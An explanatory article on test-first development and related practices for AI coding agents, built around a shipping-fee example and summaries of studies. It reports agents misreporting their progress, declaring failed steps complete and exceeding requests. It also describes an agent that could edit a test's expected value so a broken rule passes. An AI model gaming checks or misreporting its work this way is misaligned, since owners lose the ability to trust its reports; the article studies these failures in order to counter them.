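# Tests first, small commits, planning and strict types as constraints on AI coding agents

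## What are these practices, and which errors are they meant to prevent?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to change software. The model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it signals that the task is done. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all work this way. Many developers constrain how these agents work. They make the agent write a failing test before the code, settle on a plan before it starts, have it build in small steps and save each one, and choose a programming language that rejects certain mistakes before the program runs. Programmers used all four practices long before agents existed.

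A small example shows how these practices work. An online shop charges 4.90 euros for shipping, and its owner wants orders of 50 euros or more to ship free. The change may take three lines of code, but an agent can still get it wrong in at least six ways.

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it, which developers call the harness, opens files and runs programs. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, breaks an agent down into a model, a set of standing instructions, and tools the model can request, such as a command to read a file. The harness sends the model the instructions, the list of tools and the developer's request. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls.

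For the shop, the loop might run like this:

1. The agent searches the project for "shipping" and reads the file that computes the fee.
2. It edits that file so that the fee drops to zero when the order total is greater than 50.
3. It runs the project's tests.
4. It reads the result. For an order of exactly 50.00 euros the fee still comes out as 4.90, and one test fails.
5. It decides whether to go on. The failure gives it a reason to, so it changes "greater than 50" to "50 or more", runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports that the job is finished.

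A coding agent's loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes this rule for OpenAI's agent, saying that once the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, "from the agent's perspective, its work is complete". Anthropic documents the same rule for Claude Code, where a developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. Under this rule, the loop can end even if the code is wrong.

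The conversation grows with every pass because each file and each page of test output stays in it. A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear then.

### The four practices

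A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The shop needs at least two tests, one checking that shipping is free on an order of 50.00 euros and one checking that it costs 4.90 euros on an order of 49.99. In test-first work, the agent writes these tests before it changes the fee code, and checks that the first one fails while the new rule is missing.

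A plan is a written description of the intended change, which a person approves before the agent edits any file. Here it would name the function to change and settle questions that the owner's one-sentence request left open, such as whether the 50 euros are counted before or after a discount code, and whether express delivery also becomes free.

A commit is a saved, labelled snapshot of the project in a version-control system such as Git. Once the new rule works, the agent commits it under a label like "Free shipping from 50 euros". If the next change breaks the checkout, the developer can compare the two versions or return to the earlier one.

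A static type system checks a program before it runs and rejects operations on the wrong kind of data. Suppose the order total arrives from a web form as the text "50.00" and the code compares it with the number 50. A strict type checker rejects that comparison. It doesn't catch the error if the agent types 5 instead of 50, because both are numbers.

Test-driven development, which means writing one failing test and then the code that makes it pass, has the best-documented history of these practices. It goes back to the American software engineer Kent Beck. In *Canon TDD*, Beck places his "rediscovery" of it between 1994, when he wrote the testing tool SUnit, and a conference demonstration in Austin in October 1995. It became part of extreme programming, his method of building software in short cycles with small releases and frequent planning. The Agile Alliance's timeline lists a 1998 article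 on extreme programming that mentions writing the test first, and Beck's 2003 book on test-driven development. Version control and type checking developed separately and are older. Programmers had tools for both by the 1970s.

Beck's stated aims for test-driven development apply to agents with little change. Everything that used to work should still work, the new behaviour should work too, the system should be ready for the next change, and the programmer and colleagues should feel confident of all this. In *Augmented Coding*, Beck describes later building a database component with an AI assistant. He enforced test-driven development and rejected disabled tests and features he had not asked for.

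### Six errors

The table sets out the errors that developers have in mind when they impose these practices, with an example of each from the shop.

| Error | In the shop | What developers set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the wrong problem | The agent counts the order total before discounts; the owner meant after | A plan that the owner approves first |
| Code that looks right but fails | An order of exactly 50.00 euros still pays 4.90 | Tests that run the code; types, where the mistake mixes up kinds of data |
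| Regression: a later change breaks something that worked | A new gift-wrapping option brings the fee back on large orders | Running all earlier tests after each small step, with a commit to return to |
| Code nobody asked for | The agent adds a loyalty scheme | Writing only what the failing test requires; a plan that states what is out of scope |
| Stopping too early | The checkout is right, the invoice still charges 4.90, and the agent reports success | A check that has to pass before the agent may stop |
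| Losing the thread as the context window fills | Late in a long session the agent forgets that the rule covers domestic orders only | Small steps, with the plan in a file and finished work in commits, so that a fresh session can take over |

Writing tests first is meant to prevent more of these errors than any other practice. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison recommends it to guard against code that does not work, unnecessary code and later regressions, though he offers this as practical advice and gives no measurements.

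*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common the errors are. It analyzes 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real sessions in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, misreported the state of its own work in 23%, written faulty code in 18% and gone beyond the request in 10%, and one episode could fall into several categories. In the largest category, at 38%, which has no row in the table, the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated outright, for example by turning a small change to one database column into a full migration. A plan alone probably does little to prevent this, since the agent already had a clear instruction and did not follow it. The count also misses every mistake that the developer never noticed, so it very likely understates how often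 code looked right but failed later.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured regressions more directly. It gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from real Python projects. Each request started from the code left by the previous one, and after each request the researchers ran tests that the agents could not see. In 23% to 43% of the attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had previously passed. Every request began in a fresh conversation, so a context window crowded with earlier requests cannot explain these regressions.

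*Multi-step SWE* (2026), another test of agents that build on their own code, clearly shows early stopping. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Agents cited the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3% of their reports on failed steps. They also reported completion without naming any problems in 73% of the steps they passed, so a developer who reads only the report learns little about whether a step succeeded.

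Agents also stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the agent already had a correct fix. Most of that extra work was checking and exploring, which is not obviously a waste, but later edits sometimes broke the fix. Agents seem to be poor at telling whether they are done, both before and after they have a correct fix.

The evidence on long sessions is less systematic. An engineer at Anthropic reported that models lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early when it seemed to be near its limit. This behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, the next model he used. This error may therefore depend more on the model than the others do, which is relevant to whether practices designed around human weaknesses will remain useful.

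### Why "looks done" is not enough

All four practices rest on one argument, which Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code, as of August 2026, states most directly. An agent with no test or build to run stops when its work "looks done", because it has no other way to judge it. The person then has to do all the checking, and "every mistake waits for you to notice it". Willison (2026) similarly writes that if nobody has ever executed the code, it is pure luck if it works.

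An agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and the model decides this from the text in its context window. If the window holds only the owner's request and the code the model has just written, the model judges the code with the same understanding that produced it. An agent that took "50 euros or more" to mean "greater than 50" can reread its own line and find nothing wrong. A failed test adds a fact that the model did not make up and a reason to keep working. Anthropic's list of useful checks includes a test suite, a build that succeeds or fails, and a screenshot to compare with a design. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends stating a measurable goal, so that the agent cannot end the loop early by deciding for itself that the work is good enough.

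Tests and static types fit this argument exactly, because a machine can check code against both and report a pass or a failure. Plans and commits fit it only loosely, because both depend on a separate check. A machine can't run a plan, but the agent and the owner can compare the result with it. A commit preserves a good state only if some check has already shown that the state is good.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, bases its advice on the experience of its own teams and other engineers, and gives no figures. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, provide some. Their agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the 20-request chains. Compounding explains much of that gap, since twenty independent requests at 95% each would all succeed only about 36% of the time. The agents beat that figure because they sometimes repaired an earlier mistake before the chain ended.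 More tellingly, a request failed about twice as often when it started from code with an undetected mistake. When the researchers responded to each failed request by telling the agent only that verification had failed and allowing one repair, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a test broke along the way by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The agents in the same experiment already had checks they could run, because they wrote their own tests and submitted their work once those tests passed. But these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Asking the agents to review finished code did not help much either, since they judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The engineer at Anthropic saw something similar when he set up a second agent as a tester. In early runs, it found real problems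 but then justified approving the work anyway. So a check helps most when it draws on something other than the agent's existing beliefs. A test for the 50-euro order, for example, is more useful if the owner supplies the expected answer.

### Self-correction and oversight

Developers say these practices help the agent correct itself and help a person oversee the agent, but they often don't distinguish between the two reasons. Teaching material from Anthropic treats them separately. The agent first runs its checks and fixes its mistakes before an engineer sees the code. It then pastes in the actual output of the tests and the build, so that the reviewer and any later auditor have evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

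The four practices help the agent and the people overseeing it to different degrees. A type error helps the agent within seconds, usually without a person ever seeing it. A plan mostly helps the owner, who learns what the agent intends while it is still easy to object. Approving the plan doesn't tell the agent whether its code will work. Small commits help both, giving the agent a state it can return to and the reviewer a change small enough to read. Willison adds in *Using Git with coding agents* that a new session can read the recent commits to find out what happened before it started.

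A check can also end the agent's loop correctly but mislead the owner about whether the code works. Suppose the agent may edit the shop's tests, and it changes the expected fee for a 50-euro order from zero to 4.90. All tests pass and the loop ends as usual, but the owner gets a passing test report for a broken rule. For bug fixes, Anthropic therefore recommends committing the failing test first and using a hook to block edits to test files during the repair. A hook is a script that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

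Developers still do a good deal of correcting. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of their episodes, and in 91% of the resolved ones the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. That share is high partly because they counted only cases in which a developer objected, which excludes any mistake that an agent caught from a failing test and fixed on its own.

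## How does a failing test, written first, constrain an agent?

Test-driven development repeats three steps, called red, green and refactor. Red is the failing test, green is just enough code to make it pass, and in the refactor step the agent tidies the code without changing its behavior. The color names come from test tools, many of which print failures in red and passes in green.

### The cycle on the shipping fee

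The shop's code counts money in cents, and the old function charges every order the same:

```python
def shipping_fee(total_cents):
    return 490
```

The agent leaves this function alone at first and writes a test for an order of exactly 50 euros:

```python
def test_orders_from_50_euros_ship_free():
    assert shipping_fee(5000) == 0
```

When the agent runs the test, the function returns 490 and the test tool reports `assert 490 == 0`. The agent now knows two things. The new rule is missing, and this test can detect that it is missing. For the green step, it changes the function:

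```python
def shipping_fee(total_cents):
    if total_cents >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 490
```

An even shorter change, returning 0 for every order, would also pass this test, but the shop would then pay the postage on a 5-euro order. A second test prevents this by expecting 490 for an order of 4999 cents. That test already passes on the old code and must still pass after the change. Beck requires each change to pass the new test and all the previous ones.

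In the refactor step, the agent might replace the bare numbers 5000 and 490 with named constants, so that anyone who later changes the threshold finds it in one place. It then reruns both tests without changing them. Beck treats this step as optional and warns against mixing it into the green step.

Beck's version of the cycle begins with a list of the cases that the new behaviour should cover. The shop's list might include a 60-euro basket with a 15-euro discount, for which the customer should still pay 4.90 because the owner counts the total after discounts. The programmer turns one item at a time into a test, adds new cases as they come up, and stops when the list is empty. Beck considers it a mistake to write all the tests at once, because the first working code may change a decision that the other tests depend on. The list also gives an agent a more definite stopping rule than the model's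 own judgment that it has finished.

### Failing for the right reason

If the agent misspells the function's name in the test and calls `shiping_fee(5000)`, the test will fail. But it fails only because no function of that name exists, so the agent learns nothing about shipping costs.

Such a failure can hide a useless test. Suppose the misspelt test also has a weak condition, requiring only that the fee be at least 0. The agent writes the new code, corrects the misspelling and sees the test go from red to green. But the correctly spelt test would have passed on the old code too, because the old result of 490 is also at least 0. Willison's reason for confirming the failure first is that a test that already passes does not exercise the new code.

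Programmers therefore read the failure message instead of only checking that the test failed. *A red-green-refactor checklist* (blog.ploeh.dk, 2019) includes checking whether the test failed because of an assertion, a line that compares the actual result with the expected one, and whether it was the last assertion in the test. Nous Research has put similar checks into a skill, a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The agent has to confirm that the failure message is the expected one and that the test failed because the feature is missing, not because of a typo. If the function is new, the test will usually fail first because the function does not exist. The agent can then add an empty function and run the test again so that the assertion fails.

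Models sometimes write tests that fail for the wrong reason. Most of the evidence comes from research on bug reports, where a good test fails on the faulty program and passes once the developers' fix is applied. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes generated tests that compile but then crash because of an invalid setup or malformed input rather than the bug. Other tests have assertions so weak that both the faulty and the repaired program satisfy them.

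*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 unsuccessful tests from two tools by cause. The most common causes were mechanical problems, such as an error in the test environment, and mistakes in how the model built the test, such as a wrong input or an assertion on the wrong variable. One test for the web framework Django crashed because it never created the database table it needed. Misread requirements were less common. The two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are small and no longer new. The stronger one tended to make fewer of these mistakes, so current agents probably do better.

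The researchers could run each test against the finished fix. An agent at work hasn't written the fix yet, so during the red step it can judge the test only by its failure message.

### What has to come first

A test can do four jobs for an agent, and they have different deadlines.

| Job | In the shop | Latest time to write the test |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | The model reads that an order of 5000 cents should cost 0 | Before the model writes the code |
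| Give feedback on an attempt | The model writes "greater than 5000", and the run shows 490 where 0 should be | Before the model's last edit |
| Decide when to stop | The agent may not report success until the test passes | Before the agent stops |
| Guard against regressions | A new gift-wrapping option brings the fee back, and the test fails | Before the next change |

A test strictly needs to be written first only if it is meant to state the requirement. An agent could write the tests five minutes after drafting the function and still get feedback, a stopping rule and protection against regressions.

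Writing the test first mainly makes the evidence from the red step easier to get, because the old code is still in place. The agent can also get this evidence after writing the code. If the old version is in a commit, it can run the new test against that version and see the same 490. It could also break the new code on purpose and check that the test fails. Teaching slides from UT Austin therefore go too far in claiming that a test written after the code cannot prove that it detects the absence of a feature.

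Research on tests and language models has mostly studied uses of tests other than the red step. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), classifies 56 studies by how they used tests. In 35 of them, a test result guided a revision of the code, while in only 9 a test reproduced a failure. The survey relied on an AI-assisted search and is not presented as exhaustive. It also notes that having tests ready in advance doesn't show that anyone saw a relevant failure. A finding that tests help a model may therefore have little bearing on whether to write them first.

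### Tests that copy the code

The best argument for the order concerns where the expected answer comes from. Suppose the agent writes the code first and gets the boundary wrong:

```python
def shipping_fee(total_cents):
    return 0 if total_cents > 5000 else 490
```

It then reads its own function to find out what to test, sees that an order of 5000 cents falls on the paying side, and writes:

```python
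def test_fee_at_the_boundary():
    assert shipping_fee(5000) == 490
```

This test is circular. Its expected answer comes from the code it is supposed to check, so it passes because of the mistake. If someone later corrects the function to `>=`, the test fails, and an agent that trusts the test may put the mistake back. Beck warned human programmers about the same thing, saying that anyone who pastes a computed value into the expected value loses the double check that gives testing much of its value.

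Practitioners often say they work test-first with agents because an agent can't write a test that confirms its own broken code if the code doesn't exist yet. Senior engineers discussed this at a retreat in February 2026, and *The future of software engineering* (2026), the report on the retreat, claims that test-driven development gives "dramatically better results" for this reason. The report doesn't name the participants or give any measurements.

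Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of the effect in July. They gave five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, programming tasks from three standard collections and asked for ten solutions to each. They kept only programs that gave wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and from the rest took the one with the hardest fault to spot for each task. Then they asked the same models for tests in two ways:

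- In the code-first condition, the conversation already contained the task and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it.
- In the other condition, the model started a fresh conversation and saw only the task description.

A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct reference solution. Tests written after the code detected 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models detected more faults without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

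In a related comparison, a model that saw both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better than one that saw the code alone. The models seem to have made little use of the description once they had code to read. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not make up for having seen the code. Line coverage, the share of code lines the tests run, was about 95% to 99% in both conditions, so a developer who checked only coverage would have missed the difference. The researchers suspect that the tests differ in the answers they expect. A test can call the function with 5000 cents, the input where it fails, and still miss the fault because it expects the faulty result, 490.

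The study measures the effect of hiding faulty code from the model writing the tests. It doesn't quite show that tests should come first, because nobody wrote code to satisfy the tests from the fresh conversation. A developer could also hide the code after finishing it, by opening a new session and giving it only the requirement. The study left out correct programs, so it can't show how often tests written from a description would reject correct code. Even the tests from the fresh conversation missed three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

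Working test-first in a single session provides some of this separation, since the model has no new code to copy from, but it is less clear how much. Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer who writes about AI-assisted development, notes in *TDD inside the agent loop* that an agent can plan the implementation and write the test at the same time. When she had agents work test-first, some of their tests still got the "expected" answer by running the implementation a second time.

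### Who decides what the right answer is?

Someone or something has to decide that 0 is the right fee for a 50-euro order. Testers call this decider the oracle, and it can be a person, a specification or a reference program. Liang and colleagues recommend in their survey that researchers record separately who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output, and what validates that expectation. A label such as "AI-generated test" doesn't specify any of the three.

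Böckeler describes three ways to combine test-driven development with an agent, and the oracle differs in each.

**A person writes the tests.** The owner or a developer states the cases, either in code or in plain sentences that the agent turns into code, and the agent writes the implementation. The person is the oracle, deciding the correct result for each case. If the owner writes "an order of exactly 50 euros ships free", an agent that misreads the sentence will fail a test whose expected result it did not choose. This takes the most human time and covers only the cases the person thought of.

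**A person reviews each failing test.** The agent proposes the test, and the person checks that it describes the wanted behaviour before the agent continues. The person is still the oracle, provided they check the expected value. Anyone who runs the shop can spot the mistake in `shipping_fee(5000) == 490` without reading the function. A missing test is harder to spot. If the agent proposes no test for discounts, the owner may approve every test without noticing that nobody has decided how to handle them.

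**The agent writes the test, sees it fail, writes the code and sees the test pass, all on its own.** Böckeler says this is by far the most common arrangement. The test's expected result then comes from the model's own reading of the request. If orders of "50 euros or more" should ship free and the model reads this as "more than 50 euros", it can write a test for an order of 5001 cents, see it fail for the right reason, and produce code that passes. The agent has followed every step correctly, but a customer who orders exactly 50 euros' worth of goods is still charged for shipping.

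Researchers tried something close to the reviewed arrangement before coding agents were common. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), a model proposed tests, the user approved or rejected them, and the system then offered only code that agreed with the approved tests. The paper notes that this may fail when the user can't tell whether a test is right, and that answering questions takes the user's time. In *Turns out I was wrong about TDD*, Alderson describes a looser version from daily work, in which he reviews the agent's new or changed test files before he looks at the code.

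Reviewing tests early can also correct the request itself. In *Where TDD helps me in the agent loop*, a reply to Böckeler, another developer reports that writing the first few tests closely with the agent exposes assumptions that were hard to see in the original brief. A test that needs a concrete number would force the shop's owner to decide about the 60-euro basket with the discount. This benefit depends on a person being involved, because an agent working alone will pick an answer itself.

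At a second retreat, in June 2026, one participant argued that people should keep this decision: "The only thing I don't want to outsource is the acceptance criteria." Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), which records the remark, calls verification the new bottleneck because agents produce code and tests faster than teams can come to trust them. That explains why so many developers let the agent work alone, even though doing so gives them the weakest oracle.

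How weak the constraint is depends on how well agents turn a written requirement into a check. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents build checks from natural-language specifications, then ran the checks on various implementations. The benchmark scored no agent's checks as faithful on more than 63% of the tasks. For three of the four agents, the checks accepted most of the faulty behaviour even when the researchers supplied scenarios that exposed it. These agents weren't copying a mistake from their own code, so writing the checks before the code would not have helped them.

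Some developers use a second agent as a partial remedy. Swett, in *My Agent Skill for Test-Driven Development*, says that the tests agents write without coaching are "tautological" and often pointless. He has a separate agent review the test design to reduce bias, and finds its suggestions mostly right but sometimes dubious. The second agent hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, but if both run on the same model, they may well misread the requirement in the same way.

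Böckeler goes further and doubts that the red step is much use when no person is involved. A failing test then shows only that the agent ran it and saw a failure, and nobody has checked why it failed. She has stopped telling her agents to write tests first, partly because of a small experiment she ran. She uses deliberate faults in the code to check whether the finished tests catch them.

### Do models take the rule from the tests?

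If a person has supplied the right answers, the model is supposed to be able to work out what to build from tests written first. *Fragments* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, quotes the summary of the February retreat, which promotes test-driven development as "the strongest form of prompt engineering". That assumes a model will infer the rule behind a few examples and follow it.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (their survey cites it as "Do LLMs Really Follow Tests?"). They wrote 20 kinds of task, each with a description that allowed two rules. One is the general form of the shop's problem, in which a threshold could include values equal to it or only values above it. Another is to produce a list without duplicates, where the description doesn't specify whether to keep the original order or sort the result.

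For each task, the model wrote two programs from the same description and the same three example inputs. The expected outputs followed one rule for the first program and a different rule for the second. The researchers then ran each program on 30 new inputs. The model succeeded only if both programs followed the rule shown in their examples. Each kind of task had six versions, for a total of 120 pairs.

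Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, followed every rule when the description stated it in words. When only the tests conveyed the rule, it switched correctly in 60.6% of the pairs, with a 95% interval from 43.1% to 76.7%. The interval is wide because the study has only 20 kinds of task. The newer Qwen3.8-27B reached 65.8%, which is not clearly better, and the two weakest of the five models reached 11.1%. Lack of skill can't explain why the two 27B models did worse when only the tests conveyed the rule, since both could implement every rule.

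Without any tests, Qwen3.6-27B tended to interpret most descriptions one way, and it followed rule A, one of the two possible rules, 70% of the time. When the tests also called for rule A, it complied in 92.5% of cases, but when they called for rule B, it complied in only 66.9%. The tests often failed to override the model's default choice. They therefore seem to work least well as instructions when a rule is unusual, even if that is why the owner wrote them.

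Models do use the expected answers, though. The researchers also replaced the correct outputs in the examples for ordinary programming tasks with wrong ones. On one collection, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.6% of the tasks from the description alone, 94.3% with correct examples and 64.3% with wrong ones. On another, the figures were 70.9%, 79.5% and 47.4%. For this model, wrong tests in the prompt lowered the success rate much more than correct ones raised it. The choice of oracle therefore matters more when tests come first, because a mistake in a test reaches the code before anyone has run anything.

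These results apply to models that read tests but never run them. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and had them write each program in a single attempt. A coding agent would have run the three examples. Because the two rules gave different outputs on all three, a program that followed the wrong rule would have failed immediately, and the agent would have had a chance to correct it. The study therefore weakens the case for using tests to state a requirement, but not the case for using them as feedback. It also suggests stating the rule in a sentence as well as in a test as a precaution, though the researchers did not try the two together.

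Another experiment in the same paper compares showing tests to a model with running them. For each of 180 tasks, the researchers chose one set of three tests that was good at catching faulty programs and another that was bad at it. When they ran the tests on a new collection of faulty programs, the good sets caught 92.3% and the bad sets 62.0%. When they only showed the tests to the five models before they wrote code, the choice of set made a difference of at most about one percentage point, in either direction. Almost all of the faulty programs were correct solutions with one small deliberate change, so the detection rates may not carry over to the mistakes that models make themselves. In the shop example, seeing the test at exactly 5000 cents may help the model little more than seeing one at 8000 cents. But when the agent runs the tests, only the one at 5000 cents can distinguish "greater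 than 50" from "50 or more".

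## Do agents write better code when told to work tests-first?

Many developers think so. Willison calls "Use red/green TDD" a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results out of a coding agent". The advice combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- An agent does better when a person gives it good tests.
- An agent does better when it writes tests of its own.
- An agent does better when it writes each test before the code instead of afterwards.

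The shop owner's test for a 50-euro order could help an agent a great deal, even if the timing of the agent's own tests made no difference. Experiments so far strongly support giving the agent tests from a person. They give little support to having the agent add its own tests, and almost none to writing tests before the code.

### Tests that a person supplies

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from twelve Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and submits a change, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent normally never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others passed before and should still pass, so they detect regressions.

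*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent see these tests. It is a fixed workflow in which several copies of a model each have a narrow job. One copy reads the failing tests and the project and proposes a patch, and the harness runs the tests on it. For each test that still fails, another copy steps through the code with a debugger and reports the cause. The next patch draws on these reports. The loop runs up to ten times.

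With the human-written tests, TDFlow solved 94.3% of the issues. When a model wrote the tests from the issue description, TDFlow solved 68.0%, and the average cost rose from $1.01 to $4.12 per issue.

TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues for which every generated test was valid, meaning that it failed before the official fix and passed after it. This is close to its success rate with human-written tests. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as the test is right. That may go too far, because a model probably writes valid tests more often for easy or clearly described issues. Still, the model could nearly always write code that passed a correct test, but it often failed to write a correct test itself.

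The tests that guided TDFlow also graded it, so its 94.3% isn't comparable with ordinary scores on this benchmark. The researchers also left out 45 issues that their workflow couldn't run. The 68.0% may be low because TDFlow can't change a test once the loop has started, so it keeps working from a wrong test until the end.

A system also has to use the tests well. Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, to TDFlow and four other systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow solved 88.8% of the issues, while the other systems solved 48% to 61%. Technical failures removed different issues for different systems, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current agents may need less structure around them.

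### Tests that the agent writes

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. Its default prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to test.

Six models worked with this default prompt in 3,000 of the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most issues, 74.4%, and wrote at least one new test file for 83.6% of all issues. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 issues (2.4%). Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%.

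A model can do well on this benchmark while writing almost no test files, but that doesn't show that tests are useless. The models differ in many other ways, and an agent may write more tests when it has trouble with an issue. GPT-5.2 could also run the project's existing tests or type a quick check on the command line, and the researchers counted neither as a new test file.

In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others to write none.

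| Model | Added instruction | Issues where the agent switched as asked | Solved with default prompt | Solved with new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

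Providers measure and bill text in tokens, which are word fragments. None of the changes in the number of issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total stayed the same.

The two models that stopped writing test files had a much larger percentage drop in token use than in issues solved, but the drop in issues solved may be real. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval for the change in the share of issues solved runs from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers ran each prompt only once per issue, sometimes with different harness versions, and they don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

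The files may have mattered so little because of what they contained. In the five models that wrote enough files to analyze, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. On the issues it solved after writing tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 of these print statements and 5 assertions. For the shop, such a file would print the fee for a 50-euro order and leave the model to judge whether 4.90 looks right. Printing the fee can help the model understand the code, but it doesn't check the result against an expected answer.

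### Does writing the tests first help?

Chen and colleagues compared having more test files with having fewer, regardless of when the agent wrote them. Böckeler's small experiment of August 2026, described in *TDD inside the agent loop*, addresses order more directly. She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three new programs of different sizes, with unusual business rules that were unlikely to be in its training data. The medium-sized program turned raw rows of data into a text report in four stages. Every run had to produce tests that reached 80% coverage, but only the TDD runs had to proceed one failing test at a time.

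Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had produced them. Each of the five batches had two solutions written with TDD and two without. On the small and medium tasks, Opus mostly ranked the solutions without TDD highest. A TDD solution came first once, after Böckeler had strengthened the refactoring and design step in her prompt, but the other solution from the same prompt came last in that batch. On the large task, the solutions without TDD ranked both first and last.

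Mutation scores, the share of small deliberate faults that the tests detect, did not clearly differ either. On the medium task, they were 84% and 90% without TDD and ranged from 77% to 90% with it.

The sample is effectively smaller than five batches, because the three batches that used the medium task all reused the same two solutions written without TDD. If those two happened to be good, TDD lost three times for the same reason. The judge, Opus, was also inconsistent. In the first of these batches, it rated one of the two reused programs higher and found no correctness bugs in it. In the next two, it rated the other higher, and it eventually reported that the first program crashed on certain invalid numbers. Böckeler had left the definition of quality almost entirely to Opus, and she warns readers about this and about the sample size.

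The difference in token use is much clearer. TDD used 8.5 times as many tokens on the small task, about 3 times as many on the medium one and 4.9 times as many on the large one. These totals count the conversation again every time the model rereads it, so they mostly reflect the number of turns. On the medium task, the runs without TDD took 21 and 31 turns, and those with it took 61 to 117. The totals probably overstate the difference in money, since rereading stored text is cheap.

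In one batch, Böckeler also had two runs write their tests before the code but without the one-at-a-time cycle. They used about 268,000 and 620,000 tokens, fewer than either run without TDD, and Opus ranked them second and fifth out of six. The extra token use seems to come from the many small cycles, not from writing tests first. Two runs are too few to be sure, but a developer who mainly wants the expected answers written down before the code exists may not need the full procedure.

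Böckeler also asked Opus to look for an explanation in the session logs. In the runs without TDD, and in those where the agent only wrote tests first, the agent worked out the whole design before writing anything. In the TDD runs, the agent built the design one test at a time and rarely changed the form that the first test had suggested. If it didn't think of a test for some behavior, it often didn't build that behavior, and two of the TDD solutions crashed on malformed input.

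In the shop example, an agent that starts with the 50-euro test might write a function that takes only the order total. When the agent reaches the rule that only domestic orders qualify for free shipping, the function has no parameter for the country. Good refactoring would fix that, but agents seem to skip or shorten this step. This explanation of the rankings is still a hypothesis, because a model produced it after the fact from a handful of runs.

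Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reports a much larger comparison, run in September 2026, that used hidden tests instead of a judge. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust from its written specification. Of the 26 prompt versions, one added no testing instruction, and the others added a phrase such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a testing tool, or, as a joke, "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

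No technique did far better than the others. The prompt with no added instruction did well above average, and TDD did poorly. A popular testing skill that tells agents to use TDD also did poorly in the runs where agents tried to follow that advice. Luu had recorded a prediction beforehand that TDD would underperform, though with only 55% confidence.

The comparison was meant to show what happens when someone with no testing expertise names a technique and leaves the rest to the agent. In most cases the agent wrote the tests it would have written anyway, or applied the technique superficially. For example, agents tested a feature that handles four streams of data with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the code mixed them up. A test of the shop's billing and delivery addresses would have the same flaw if it used one address for both.

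A better-designed TDD prompt might therefore have done better. Luu also warns against reading much into the exact ranking, although 40 runs per condition on IMAP, an email protocol, gave similar results.

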